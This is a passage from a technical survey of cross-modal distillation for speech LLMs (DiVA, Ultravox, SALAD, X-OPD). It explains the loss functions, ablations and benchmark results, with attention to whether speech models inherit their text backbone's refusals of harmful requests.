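By definition, the KL divergence equals F(1) − F(0) − F′(0), the height of F at 1 above its tangent line at 0. The second derivative of F at s is the variance of ε under the probabilities at s. The variance of anything confined to a range of width w is at most w²/4, so F is at most w²/8 above its tangent at 1. Since w is at most twice the largest absolute difference, the second form follows. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) derives that form in a similar way.

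The bound connects to DiVA's loss because each logit difference is a row of O multiplied by the difference in hidden states. If R is the length of the longest row and D is the distance between the hidden states, no logit can differ by more than R × D, so

KL ≤ R² D² / 2

Halving the distance therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Unlike the lemma, the bound gives a guarantee for near misses, but it can be loose. For adapter A, R is 4 and D is 0.45, so the bound is 1.62 nats, about seven times the true value.

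Wu and Xu also show that the probability of any outcome can change by at most half the largest logit difference. If no logit differs by more than 0.1, the chance that the answer opens with a refusal changes by at most five percentage points. The text model's own logits may vary by more than 0.1 between runs of the same prompt. When Wu and Xu ran each prompt through Qwen2.5-7B alone and then in a batch of 50, the largest logit difference averaged 0.28, and the most likely next token changed on 1% of prompts.

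### Why distance instead of KL

One of the two practical reasons Held and colleagues give for using distance is that it takes less computation. Comparing two hidden states takes a few thousand operations, while computing one full set of logits takes about 500 million multiplications. But this difference is small relative to the total when DiVA compares a single position, because Llama performs billions of multiplications at each of the 448 or more positions it reads.

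The other reason for training on distance is that it makes training smoother. The evidence is a toy experiment with no language model. The teacher and the student were each a single vector, and a random matrix turned them into probabilities over 32,000 tokens. After 100 steps of gradient descent, students trained on distance had a lower KL divergence than students trained on KL divergence itself, and the gap grew with the length of the vectors.

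The toy setting suits the distance loss because the student can move straight towards the teacher, whereas DiVA's adapter can change the hidden state only through Llama's 32 frozen layers. The experiment helped Held and colleagues choose a loss without training full-scale models, so it is weak evidence about how the two losses compare in a full system.

Work on image classifiers gives some independent support for squared error. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that squared error on the logits matched the student to the teacher more closely than KL divergence did at any temperature. But when some of the training images had wrong labels, exact matching hurt training, and KL worked better. When the student was much smaller than the teacher, training on KL first and squared error afterwards could work better than distilling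 directly. DiVA's student and teacher share a backbone, so they don't have this difference in size, but a mumbled recording can still make an exact match impossible.

### How much one token can guarantee

An answer has many tokens and DiVA's output loss covers one. The divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(whole answer) = KL(token 1) + KL(token 2) + …

with each later term averaged over the earlier tokens that the text model would write. Driving the first term to zero puts no limit on the others. When the backbone writes its second token, it does not reuse the final hidden state that DiVA matched. It reads the token it chose and consults the audio vectors again through attention. If each of 200 tokens diverged by 0.02 nats, the total would be 4 nats, and an answer typical of text mode would be about 55 times less likely in speech mode.

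Held and colleagues cite earlier work showing that next-token probabilities reveal a great deal about the prompt that produced them. If so, an adapter that matches those probabilities must have conveyed much of the request. This seems right, but some details may still be lost. AudioChatLlama confused Joseph Scaliger with Joseph Schumpeter, and an answer about either man could easily open with "Joseph", so the first-token probabilities might barely distinguish them.

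Matching hidden states may help here. The KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens that the text model is very unlikely to choose, while the distance between two hidden states counts every difference, including ones that hardly affect the next word. For example, the hidden state after a question about Scaliger may differ from the one after a question about Schumpeter even if "Joseph" is the likely next word in both. This conjecture, if true, would be a better reason to use distance than the computation it saves.

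For refusals, the start of the answer is a sensible place to look, because safety training often acts mainly on the opening tokens. The first token alone may be too early, since "I can't help with that" and "I'd start by checking the battery" both begin with "I" or something close to it. The refusal becomes visible only in the next token or two.

In practice, matching one token was enough for reasonable short answers. But DiVA's question-answering prompt asked for "a simple single sentence", so the results show little about drift over a long reply. Held and colleagues also tested only single exchanges.

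### Removing one loss at a time

They then trained versions of DiVA with only one of the losses, and others with a different adapter. An automatic grader scores question answering by comparing each answer with a reference. The classification score is the average of four tests of emotion, sarcasm and humour. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over seven languages.

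| Version | Question answering | Classification | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DiVA | 55.17 | 48.70 | 13.80 |
| Output loss only | 52.55 | 34.69 | 0.53 |
| Input loss only | 35.43 | 32.21 | 0.01 |
| Both losses, adapter trained from scratch | 47.63 | 47.27 | 0.00 |
| Both losses, plain network as adapter | 29.48 | 33.85 | 0.00 |

The paper describes the question-answering column as an average over two test sets, but the column probably shows only one of them, HeySquad. Its 55.17 matches DiVA's HeySquad score, while the average would be about 54.4.

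Matching speech to text at the input is evidently not enough to carry over the text model's behaviour. With the input loss alone, the model was often incoherent, writing stray headings or sentences only vaguely related to the question even when the loss was low. Small errors in the input vectors can have large effects on a language model, and the hundreds of vectors with no target may have made the problem worse.

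That incoherent model still scored 35.43 on question answering, so a score well above zero doesn't show that a model is coherent. The model trained with the output loss alone scored 52.55, higher than every rival system that Held and colleagues tested. Adding the input loss raised the score by a modest 2.6 points.

On translation, however, the model trained on the output loss alone did far worse than full DiVA. Each test item combined a typed instruction to translate from English into another language with a recording of an English sentence. The model replied to the sentence instead of translating it. An automatic language detector found the right language in 1.4% of its outputs, compared with 74% for full DiVA.

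The output loss explains the failure. During training, the adapter had to reproduce the reply that Llama would give to the transcript, with no typed instruction in the prompt. It could do this with vectors that both conveyed the sentence and acted as an instruction to reply to it. The adapter that Wang and colleagues trained on transcripts had the same kind of fault.

With the input loss, the last few vectors resemble the ordinary embeddings of the spoken words. Held and colleagues believe this lets Llama reason over typed and spoken input together, so a typed "translate this" can refer to the recording. The result shows that a model can match text mode well without an instruction and fail badly once the user adds one.

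This matters for alignment as well as translation. Developers of voice assistants usually type their standing instructions, such as a rule against giving medical advice. A speech LLM that answers the user well but ignores typed text could ignore those rules.

Full DiVA wrote in the right language 28% of the time for Japanese and 60% for Mandarin, partly because Llama 3 tends to write those languages in Latin letters. It averaged about 86% over the other five languages, compared with 91% for Qwen 2 Audio.

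The models with one loss trained for longer than the main model. Held gives 7,000 steps for the output-only model in *Model Card for Diva Llama 3*, and the same number for the input-only one, while the main model had 4,300. Extra training would be expected to help, so it probably doesn't explain their failures.

When the adapter did not start from Whisper's decoder weights, the question-answering score fell by 7.5 points and translation fell to zero, though classification hardly changed. Replacing the adapter with a plain network hurt performance much more. A limited dataset may be too small for an adapter to learn from scratch where the words are in the audio. If so, DiVA's small training needs depend partly on Whisper, the 1.5-billion-parameter recogniser whose weights it reuses.

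### Ultravox: matching every token of the answer

Ultravox, from Fixie AI, is the main alternative. When it appeared in June 2024, it combined Whisper with Llama 3 (Willison, 2024, *10th June 2024*). Its adapter is simpler than DiVA's. By default, it joins eight neighbouring encoder vectors into one and passes the result through a small network, so longer recordings produce more vectors.

Fixie AI's *ultravox_model.py* shows how the loss works. The same language model runs twice, once on the audio and once on the text, and the code compares its probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every token of the answer. With n answer tokens and a temperature τ, the loss is

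loss = (1/n) Σ KL( softmax(z_text / τ) ‖ softmax(z_speech / τ) )

A τ above 1 flattens both distributions, so less likely tokens count for more. At a τ of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The code also has a hard-distillation option, which uses only the words of the answer. It has no equivalent of DiVA's input loss.

The loss covers the whole answer, so it directly penalizes the adapter for errors in later tokens. Computing it requires answer text, which need not come from the backbone. The *Model Card for Ultravox* for version 0.7 describes training an adapter for a frozen GLM 4.6 backbone on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. In the DeSTA2.5 experiments, answers from another model caused trouble because the adapter had to reproduce that model's words. Ultravox's adapter doesn't have to learn Llama's style, because its targets at each position are the backbone's own probabilities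 for the next token. But it learns to match GLM only along the answers Llama wrote, and GLM's own answers may be different.

Training takes little compute. Fixie AI reports that version 0.4 of *Ultravox* took two to three hours to train on eight GPUs, with everything frozen except the adapter. Version 0.7 also fine-tunes the Whisper encoder. Fixie AI says developers can fine-tune the language model afterwards and keep the same adapter. If that holds, new safety training in text would carry over to speech with no further work. This is plausible for small changes to the language model, but Fixie AI gives no measurements of refusals to support it. Retraining the adapter is quick enough that a cautious developer would probably do so.

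In the ACL tests, the Llama 3 version of Ultravox was also weak at translation, though less so than output-only DiVA. It averaged 5.7 BLEU, against 13.8 for the full DiVA model and 5.1 for BLSP, the hard-distillation system. Held and colleagues conclude that output distillation alone falls short for translation. The comparison fits their experiment with the input loss, but Ultravox also differs from DiVA in its adapter and data, so the missing input loss may explain only part of the gap.

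Fixie AI has since added speech translation recordings to the training data. In its own tests, version 0.7 scores 35.4 on English to German, compared with 27.6 for DiVA. Version 0.7 also uses GLM 4.6, a far larger and newer model than Llama 3 8B, so the improvement doesn't show whether the loss alone would now be enough.

### Spoken questions and the choice of backbone

Question answering is the fairest test of the inheritance idea among these benchmarks because the words contain nearly everything the model needs. Held and colleagues used human recordings from HeySquad, which has about 4,000 question-answer pairs, and Spoken Dialect QA, which has 494 questions, each recorded in ten regional accents of English. The last column below averages results across the ten accents.

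| Model | Backbone | Hours of training audio | HeySquad | Spoken Dialect QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 3,500 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| SALMONN | Alpaca 7B | 4,400 | 48.9 | 46.6 |
| BLSP | Llama 2 | about 20,000 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2 Audio | Qwen2 7B | over 370,000 | 46.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen Audio | Qwen 7B | about 50,000 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| Ultravox | Llama 3 8B | about 10,000 | 43.2 | 41.7 |

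DiVA scored highest for every accent, and its scores ranged only from 51.9 for North India to 55.2 for Australia. Held and colleagues also read 50 answers from each of several models to see whether they had followed the prompt. Qwen Audio repeated the question instead of answering it in 30% of cases, SALMONN in 8% and Qwen 2 Audio in 4%. DiVA always tried to answer, although it was trained only on recordings and transcripts. In a separate study, users preferred DiVA to Qwen 2 Audio.

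Some of DiVA's lead could come from Llama 3 being a better text model. To check, Held and colleagues built cascades in which Whisper transcribed the questions and different text models answered them. Across the ten accents, the Llama 3 cascade beat the Qwen one by an average of 4.9 points, while DiVA beat Qwen 2 Audio by 10.4. The Llama 3 cascade beat the Llama 2 one by 3.0 points, and DiVA beat BLSP by 9.5. This suggests that the text model accounts for about half of DiVA's lead over Qwen 2 Audio and about a third of its lead over BLSP. The comparison omits SALMONN, the strongest rival on these questions.

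Ultravox is another control because it shares DiVA's backbone, yet it scored 12 points lower on HeySquad. That gap must come from the audio side, though not necessarily from the loss.

None of these comparisons shows how much of Llama 3's ability DiVA keeps. That would require comparing DiVA with a cascade in which Whisper feeds the same Llama 3 8B, or with Llama 3 reading the correct transcripts. The appendix compares the cascades with one another but not with DiVA.

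Billa ran the matched comparison for a later Ultravox, version 0.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, and found it much closer to text than the ACL scores would suggest. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its agreement with a cascade was 0.65 out of 1 when the cascade used a different backbone and 0.78 when it used the same one. The error rates of Ultravox and the same-backbone cascade were statistically indistinguishable. Billa used clean synthesised speech, which is easier than HeySquad's human recordings, and the newer version may also be better. Even so, the result suggests that a loss on the output alone can bring a speech LLM close to its backbone when the request is entirely in the audio.

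## Distilling when the backbone is also being trained

Many developers train the backbone on speech along with the adapter. *BLSP-KD* gives the usual reason, which is that speech contains accents, background noise and tone that were absent from a text model's training, and that the adapter is small compared with the backbone, so it may not be able to handle them alone.

### Why the original model has to stay as teacher

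With a frozen backbone, one model can be both teacher and student, because its text mode never changes. This is no longer safe when the backbone is also being trained, because training can lower the KL divergence between the two modes by changing either one, including text mode, which had the better answers. In the earlier example, text mode refuses a harmful request nine times in ten and speech mode six times in ten. Lowering text mode's refusal rate to match speech mode's would remove the divergence, but the model would then refuse only six times in ten in either mode.

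The remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original backbone as the teacher and update only the speech LLM's weights. The developer has to hold both language models in memory during training but can discard the copy afterwards.

*CORD* (2026), from researchers at Baidu, instead uses the speech LLM's own current text mode as the teacher. This teacher lacks any ability that the speech LLM has already lost on typed input, and it can drift further during training.

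With a separate teacher, there are three sets of probabilities to compare. Let Q be the original backbone and P the speech LLM, with x the text and a the audio as before. Cuervo and colleagues define two quantities, the second of which they call misalignment:

forgetting = KL( Q(y | x) ‖ P(y | x) )

mismatch = KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | a) )

The distillation loss skips the middle term and compares the two ends:

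distillation loss = KL( Q(y | x) ‖ P(y | a) )

Suppose the original backbone refuses a request with probability 0.9, and the speech LLM refuses it with probability 0.8 when it is given as text and 0.6 when it is given as speech. Then forgetting is 0.04 nats, mismatch is 0.09 nats and the distillation loss is 0.23 nats. The loss is not the sum of the other two because KL divergences don't add in this way.

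The distillation loss does not include the speech LLM's text mode, P(y | x). In principle, the model could get worse at text even if it answers speech exactly as the original model answered text. Shared weights make that less likely, but developers usually still mix in some text training.

### Copying the recording or copying the teacher

A developer who trains the backbone also has to choose its training target. The usual target is the ground-truth text, the words that actually came next in the recording. The alternative is soft distillation from the teacher.

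Suppose an audiobook reader says "the old man closed the" and the original model expects "door" with probability 0.7 and "shutters" with probability 0.01. The book continues with "shutters". Training on the ground truth raises the probability of "shutters" and lowers that of "door", even if the speech LLM's predictions already matched the original's. Distillation changes nothing in that case. For either loss, the gradient on each token's logit is

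P(v) − target(v)

This is zero as soon as the student matches the teacher if the target is the teacher's probabilities, but if the target is the ground truth, it is zero only on average, and only if the recordings are a fair sample of the language the original model learned. Large speech collections are not a fair sample. Cuervo and colleagues sorted text and speech corpora into 64 subject areas and found that the speech was concentrated in a few of them.

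### SALAD's mixed loss

Cuervo and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this choice directly while developing SALAD, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their loss blends the two targets:

loss = α × distillation loss + (1 − α) × ground-truth loss

An α of 0 is ordinary training on the recorded words, and an α of 1 is pure distillation.

The training sequences alternate between text and speech from the same passage. Text stretches last 10 to 30 words and speech stretches 5 to 15, with lengths drawn at random. For example, the speech LLM might receive 20 words as text, then 10 as audio, and then predict the next 15 as text. For each of those 15 predictions, the teacher receives the entire preceding passage as text. The loss includes only positions where the next item is text.

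This works on any transcribed recording and needs no questions or answers. It also suits the models Cuervo and colleagues used, the base versions of Qwen2.5, which had pretraining but no instruction or preference training. SALAD can therefore show whether knowledge and next-word predictions are preserved when the backbone changes, but not whether refusals are, because a base model has no refusal training.

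The encoder is Mimi, a lightweight speech tokeniser that can process audio as it arrives. Its output is much less like text than Whisper's, and Cuervo and colleagues chose it partly as a worst case. The encoder stays frozen while the adapter and the whole language model train.

### What changed as distillation's share rose

They trained the 3B model with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, on 2 billion to 12 billion tokens. Most runs used two large collections of natural speech, LibriHeavy (audiobooks) and part of Emilia (conversational speech). They measured forgetting and mismatch on educational web text converted to speech with a synthesiser.

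With α at 0, more training made mismatch worse. The speech LLM's two modes drifted apart as it learned to predict audiobooks and conversation. With any distillation in the mix, mismatch fell as training went on, even though the natural speech covered few subjects and the test covered many. Cuervo and colleagues fitted a curve to each setting:

mismatch = E + B × D^(−β)

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor, which further training on the same data would not lower. E was 0.32 at α = 0.25 and fell to 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13 as α rose to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

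The mismatch floor for pure distillation is partly an extrapolation, because the fitted curve comes within 5% of it only after about 48 billion tokens, four times the largest budget in these runs. But the curve falls only from about 0.17 at 2 billion tokens to 0.14 at 12 billion, so most of the possible improvement on this data comes early.

Forgetting varied less. It was greatest with α at 0 and rose slowly with more training, whatever the mix. The effect on text benchmarks was small, with pure distillation slightly ahead of ground-truth training. In these experiments, distillation mainly helped speech mode.

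The training data also mattered. When Cuervo and colleagues trained on synthesised web text instead of natural speech, pure distillation had a fitted floor of 0.04, the lowest mismatch of all, and the best scores on spoken benchmarks. Ground-truth training on the same synthesised text outscored some models with lower mismatch, even though its own mismatch still grew with scale. Covering the right subjects can apparently raise benchmark scores without making the two modes agree, so a good score does not prove inheritance.

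### Synthesising only what the model gets wrong

Converting a whole web corpus to synthetic speech is expensive, and synthetic voices are much less varied than real ones. SALAD's two-stage recipe uses a small amount of synthetic speech where it should help most.

In the first stage, the model trains by pure distillation on 141,612 hours of natural speech. In the second, Cuervo and colleagues group a web corpus into 128 clusters of similar text and synthesise a small sample from each. They measure the distillation loss on each sample, and then choose more text to synthesise with probability

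P(cluster) ∝ size × (loss)^γ

Setting γ to 0 draws text at random from the corpus. They used a γ of 5, so a cluster with twice the loss of another of equal size supplies 32 times as much text. Before sampling, they dropped the 19 clusters that the synthesiser read worst, which mostly contained text such as academic citations, web addresses and foreign languages. They synthesised about 1,400 hours of speech, equal to 1% of the natural speech. The most heavily sampled subject was molecular biology.

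On the 3B model, the second stage raised average accuracy on six spoken benchmarks from 68.5% to 72.0%. The same amount of synthetic speech drawn at random would have raised it to about 70.3%, so roughly half of the gain came from choosing the text and half from adding synthetic speech. A γ above 5 did worse than a random draw except at the smallest budgets.

The table below gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The last two columns show how many points each system lost relative to its original text model reading the same questions, so a negative number is a gain.

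| System | Accuracy on speech | Lost on speech | Lost on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-3B (cascade) | 73.8 | 2.5 | – |
| SALAD-3B, first stage | 68.5 | 8.0 | – |
| SALAD-3B, both stages | 72.0 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B (cascade) | 79.4 | 2.2 | – |
| SALAD-7B, first stage | 73.9 | 7.9 | – |
| SALAD-7B, both stages | 75.4 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
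| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| DiVA (Llama 3.1 8B) | 52.6 | 26.1 | 3.0 |

Cuervo and colleagues estimate that SALAD comes close to Qwen2.5-Omni with less than a tenth of the audio. It still trails a cascade built on the same text model by about two points at 3B and four at 7B.

The strong results in the text column may not be due to distillation alone. In both training stages, a third of the batches were ordinary text from a pretraining corpus. This is called replay, and *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) cites earlier work that found it the most effective way to prevent forgetting during speech training. The paper does not compare the final models with versions trained without replay.

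DiVA's row shows a three-point loss on text, though Held and colleagues describe a frozen backbone, which should lose nothing. Cuervo and colleagues found that the publicly released weights differ from the standard Llama 3.1 8B, which explains this loss. The test format probably contributes to the loss on speech, since most of the prompts include several worked examples in audio and DiVA was trained on single sentences.

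All the benchmark questions in the table are synthetic speech, in the same voice used in SALAD's second stage. To check that the model hadn't just learned that voice, Cuervo and colleagues tested it on two of the benchmarks with a male voice from another synthesiser. The 3B model's accuracy went from 52.5% to 52.4% on one and from 76.7% to 74.3% on the other, still well above its first-stage 65.5%. In the only test on natural speech, a small one, the model continued 300 audiobook passages. An AI judge rated its continuations as highly as the original model's, but this is little evidence of how well it handles spoken questions.

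### The same choice in a model that also speaks

*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) applies the same kind of blended loss to a model that produces speech. Given the spoken start of a passage, the model writes each following word as text before speaking it. The teacher, the original Qwen3-0.6B, reads the transcript and supervises the written words.

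Chou and colleagues compared no protection, text replay alone, and replay with increasing weight on a distillation loss. On Known-1000, a test of completing factual statements, replay alone helped, adding distillation helped further, and scores generally rose with the distillation weight. Distillation also improved the model's answers to typed prompts, although the loss applied only to speech input. This supports the idea that distilling on speech keeps the shared weights from drifting in ways that hurt text performance.

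The distilled speech model still performed far worse than the original text model. Given five attempts, it completed 22.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 77.9% for the text model. A larger version, built on Qwen3-1.7B and trained on 135,000 hours of speech, reached 37.9%, compared with 86.6% for its text model. Some of the failures may be in pronunciation, because the speech models had to say the answer clearly enough for a recogniser to transcribe it, but that seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

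### Separate channels for typed and spoken requests

SALAD and the work by Chou and colleagues started from base models. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; this Wang is not the lead author of BLSP) started from a finished assistant. The student was Qwen2.5-Omni, which already handled speech, and the teacher was its text counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

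The student is trained through two channels. In the text-to-text channel, it receives a written question and learns to answer as the teacher does, which counters forgetting directly. In the speech-to-text channel, the student receives the question as speech while the teacher receives it as text. The questions came from OpenOrca, a public set of written instructions, and the synthesiser CosyVoice 2 converted them to speech. The training data comprised 22,456 text examples and 44,753 speech examples.

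In either channel, the loss is

loss = − Σ ln P(answer tokens) + λ τ² × KL

The first term trains the model to reproduce a written answer, either from OpenOrca or written by the teacher. The second is a KL term with a temperature τ, as in Ultravox. Raising τ shrinks the gradients by a factor of about τ², so the KL term is multiplied by τ² to compensate. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and τ to 2.

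The table gives VoiceBench scores, overall and for the instruction-following part. The teacher's row is for text input only. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Training | Speech, overall | Speech, instructions | Text, overall | Text, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 75.08 | 53.33 | 78.60 | 59.70 |
| Speech channel, OpenOrca's answers | 71.25 | 47.39 | – | – |
| The same, with KL | 74.40 | 53.47 | – | – |
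| Speech channel, teacher's answers | 75.66 | 53.56 | 78.95 | 57.50 |
| The same, with KL | 75.76 | 55.61 | – | – |
| Both channels, teacher's answers | 77.19 | 58.40 | 79.86 | 61.60 |
| Teacher (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | – | – | 82.81 | 71.15 |

Training on OpenOrca's answers made the assistant worse than before, but training on the same questions with the teacher's answers did not. The source of the answers is therefore a more likely cause than the dataset being too small, which is what Wang and colleagues suspect. The source was also the more likely cause when Lu and colleagues trained Llama on Qwen's answers.

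The KL term recovered most of the performance lost by training on OpenOrca's answers, but added only 0.1 points when the teacher had written the answers. This small gain is expected, because hard and soft distillation push the student in the same direction on average. SALAD found a large effect because it compared the teacher's probabilities with words the teacher hadn't written.

The speech channel alone added only 0.58 points on spoken requests, and it lowered instruction following on typed requests by 2.2 points. Adding the text channel raised the speech score by another 1.5 points, more than the speech channel had added, and more than reversed the loss on typed requests. Wang and colleagues didn't test the text channel by itself, and the run with both channels also had more data, so it isn't clear that the speech channel was needed for most of the gain.

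Together, the two channels closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher on speech (from 7.7 points to 5.6) and slightly more on text. These are single runs without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. The result also may not hold for other models. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *X-OPD* that similar training on a text teacher's answers widened Qwen3-Omni's average shortfall on speech from 11.3% to 19.6%.

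The experiment shows almost nothing about whether a speech model inherits refusals from its teacher, because Qwen2.5-Omni had almost no room to improve. It refused 99.8% of VoiceBench's harmful spoken requests before any distillation and 99.2% afterwards, while its teacher refused 98.9% in text. The training questions were clean synthetic readings of written prompts, so gains on accented, noisy or rambling speech remain untested.

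### When to freeze the backbone

If the aim is for speech-mode answers to match the original text model's, a frozen backbone is the better default. It rules out forgetting, so any remaining difference must come from the audio side, which makes its cause much easier to find. The teacher also needs no extra memory.

Freezing the backbone does not by itself bring a model's performance on speech closer to its performance on text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Freeze-Omni, a speech LLM with a frozen backbone and a trained encoder and adapter, scored 54.7 on spoken VoiceBench requests, while its backbone scored 79.1 on text. Shao and colleagues' speech model, built on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B and trained on that backbone's own free replies, came within about five points of the backbone on the same benchmark. That is as close as the two-channel method got with a trained backbone, although the two groups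 scored VoiceBench somewhat differently. With a good training target, freezing the backbone doesn't seem to lower scores much.

*BLSP-KD* contains the most direct test of unfreezing the backbone, and it found little gain. It used partial LoRA, which applies LoRA only at speech positions. Text positions use the original weights, so text mode is unchanged and the degenerate solution disappears. It scored each version by how much its wording overlapped with the text model's own answers, where 100 means identical. Compared with training only the adapter and encoder, adapting the backbone as well raised the translation score from 48.9 to 49.4 but lowered the score on general questions from 47.1 to 46.3.

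Results from a search model suggest that training the backbone may do more harm in larger models. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) describes a system that turns text, images and audio into vectors for search. At 0.9 billion parameters, adding LoRA to its backbone raised scores for every kind of media by 1.1 to 5.7 points but lowered the text score by 3.1 points. At 2.3 billion, it lowered every score, including speech by 10.5 points. A search model has no answers to match, so this is only a hint for assistants.

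Training the backbone makes more sense when the adapter has a harder job. SALAD's encoder produces vectors that resemble sounds more than words, and a model that speaks must also learn to produce audio. Cuervo and colleagues didn't test a frozen backbone, so their results don't show how much training it helped. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) uses an intermediate approach, inserting new layers for speech and freezing all the original ones. The new layers can still affect text performance, so freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that it is preserved.

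In a model like Qwen2.5-Omni, speech training has already changed the backbone, and freezing it would not restore the abilities it lost. Anyone starting from such a model should use the original text model as the teacher, if it's still available, and train on typed requests as well as spoken ones.

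## Correcting the speech model on its own answers

In the training methods described so far, the speech LLM predicts each token after reading earlier tokens from a text model's answer, a dataset or a transcript. Once deployed, it reads its own earlier tokens instead, including any mistakes.

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained this way is never trained on its own errors, as *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains, so the partial answers it has to continue when deployed differ from the ones in its training data.

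If speech mode had a 1 in 200 chance at each token of writing something the text model would not, the chance of at least one such error over 200 tokens would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. After AudioChatLlama wrote Schumpeter instead of Scaliger, for example, it had to continue an answer that its training had not prepared it for.

An early remedy was to feed a model some of its own predictions during training while keeping the original sentence as the target. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes the flaw in this method. If the sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to repeat the word. A teacher that reads the model's words can adapt the target to them.

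In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports a test of this method with a teacher and student of the same size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the teacher solved 20.5% of the problems and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. Training on the student's own answers worked better than training on fixed ones, and the distilled students outperformed the teacher.

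How much exposure bias matters for language models is not settled. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) cites a 2019 study that found exposure bias to be a less serious problem in text generation than widely believed.

### How X-OPD scores an answer

Cao and colleagues, at Tencent and Zhejiang University, applied on-policy distillation to speech in March 2026 and called their method X-OPD. The student is Qwen3-Omni-A3B-Instruct and the teacher is its text counterpart, Qwen3-A3B-Instruct. Training changes the student's whole language model but leaves the audio encoder and adapter frozen, the opposite of DiVA's approach. One round works like this:

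1. Take a request that exists both as text and as a recording.
2. Have the student write four answers, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. Give the teacher the text of the request and each answer, and note the probability it assigns to every token the student wrote.
4. Compare the two models' probabilities to get a score for each token.
5. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

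The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads each answer once, and the developer needs only one number from it per token.

With Q for the teacher, P for the student, x for the text and a for the audio, the score for a spoken request is the cross-modal advantage:

A_cross = ln Q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P(yₜ | a, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student also answers the typed version of the request, and the score for those answers is the in-modal advantage:

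A_in = ln Q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The in-modal advantage corrects forgetting directly, since it compares the two models on the same text.

In the earlier example, the text model refuses the harmful request with probability 0.9 and speech mode refuses it with probability 0.6. The score is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or +0.41, if the student's answer opens with a refusal, and ln(0.1 / 0.4), or −1.39, if it opens any other way.

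Training then increases

λ × average(r × A_in) + (1 − λ) × average(r × A_cross)

where the averages run over the tokens of each answer and then over the four answers. The factor r is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the answer. It equals 1 when an update begins and changes as the student's probabilities change. Cao and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

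### Why the average score is minus the reverse KL

In the refusal example, the student opens with a refusal 60% of the time, so its average score is

0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × (−1.39) ≈ −0.31

This is minus the KL divergence with speech mode as the reference. The same thing holds for any vocabulary, because the student's tokens arrive in proportion to P:

Σ P(v) [ln Q(v) − ln P(v)] = −Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)] = −KL(P ‖ Q)

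KL(P ‖ Q), with the student P first, is the reverse KL. Ultravox and SALAD minimise the forward KL, KL(Q ‖ P).

Making high-scoring tokens more likely also reduces the reverse KL. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

Σ P(v) ∇ln P(v) × A(v) − Σ P(v) ∇ln P(v)

The right-hand sum is the gradient of Σ P(v), which is zero because Σ P(v) is always 1. This leaves the update in step 5, averaged over the tokens the student would write. The update is a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the teacher supplying a reward at every token instead of one for the whole answer. Drawing four answers instead of one halves the random error in the estimate.

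The two divergences penalise different failures. If the text model complies with a harmful request one time in a thousand and speech mode complies one time in ten, the forward KL is 0.10 nats and the reverse KL is 0.37. If the rates are swapped, so that speech mode almost never does something the text model does one time in ten, the forward KL is 0.37 and the reverse KL is 0.10. Reverse KL therefore penalises speech mode more for doing what the text model avoids than for dropping what the text model occasionally does. This makes it useful for preventing harmful answers, but less useful for preserving an occasional refusal of a borderline request.

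If the student opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", the teacher will probably give that token a very low score. But it may not penalize the tokens that follow, because once the answer begins with "Sure", the teacher may also assign a high probability to a compliant continuation. On-policy distillation is therefore probably better at preventing a bad opening than at teaching a model to recover from one.

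The same problem arises outside safety. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) observes that on-policy distillation relies on the teacher to reliably judge the student's half-finished reasoning. Before distillation, the paper therefore trains the teacher to finish the student's partial answers correctly.

*Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) reports that, on maths problems, many high-loss tokens are not real mistakes, and correcting one token often fails to fix the rest of the answer. X-OPD's formula may share this weakness, because it credits each token only with its own score and so doesn't penalise a token for errors it causes later in the answer.

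### What X-OPD changed in Qwen3-Omni

Cao and colleagues took prompts from two public collections, Tulu 3 and NaturalReasoning, used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite them in a conversational style, and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser. They discarded any recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, which left 27,847 prompts and about 232 hours of audio.

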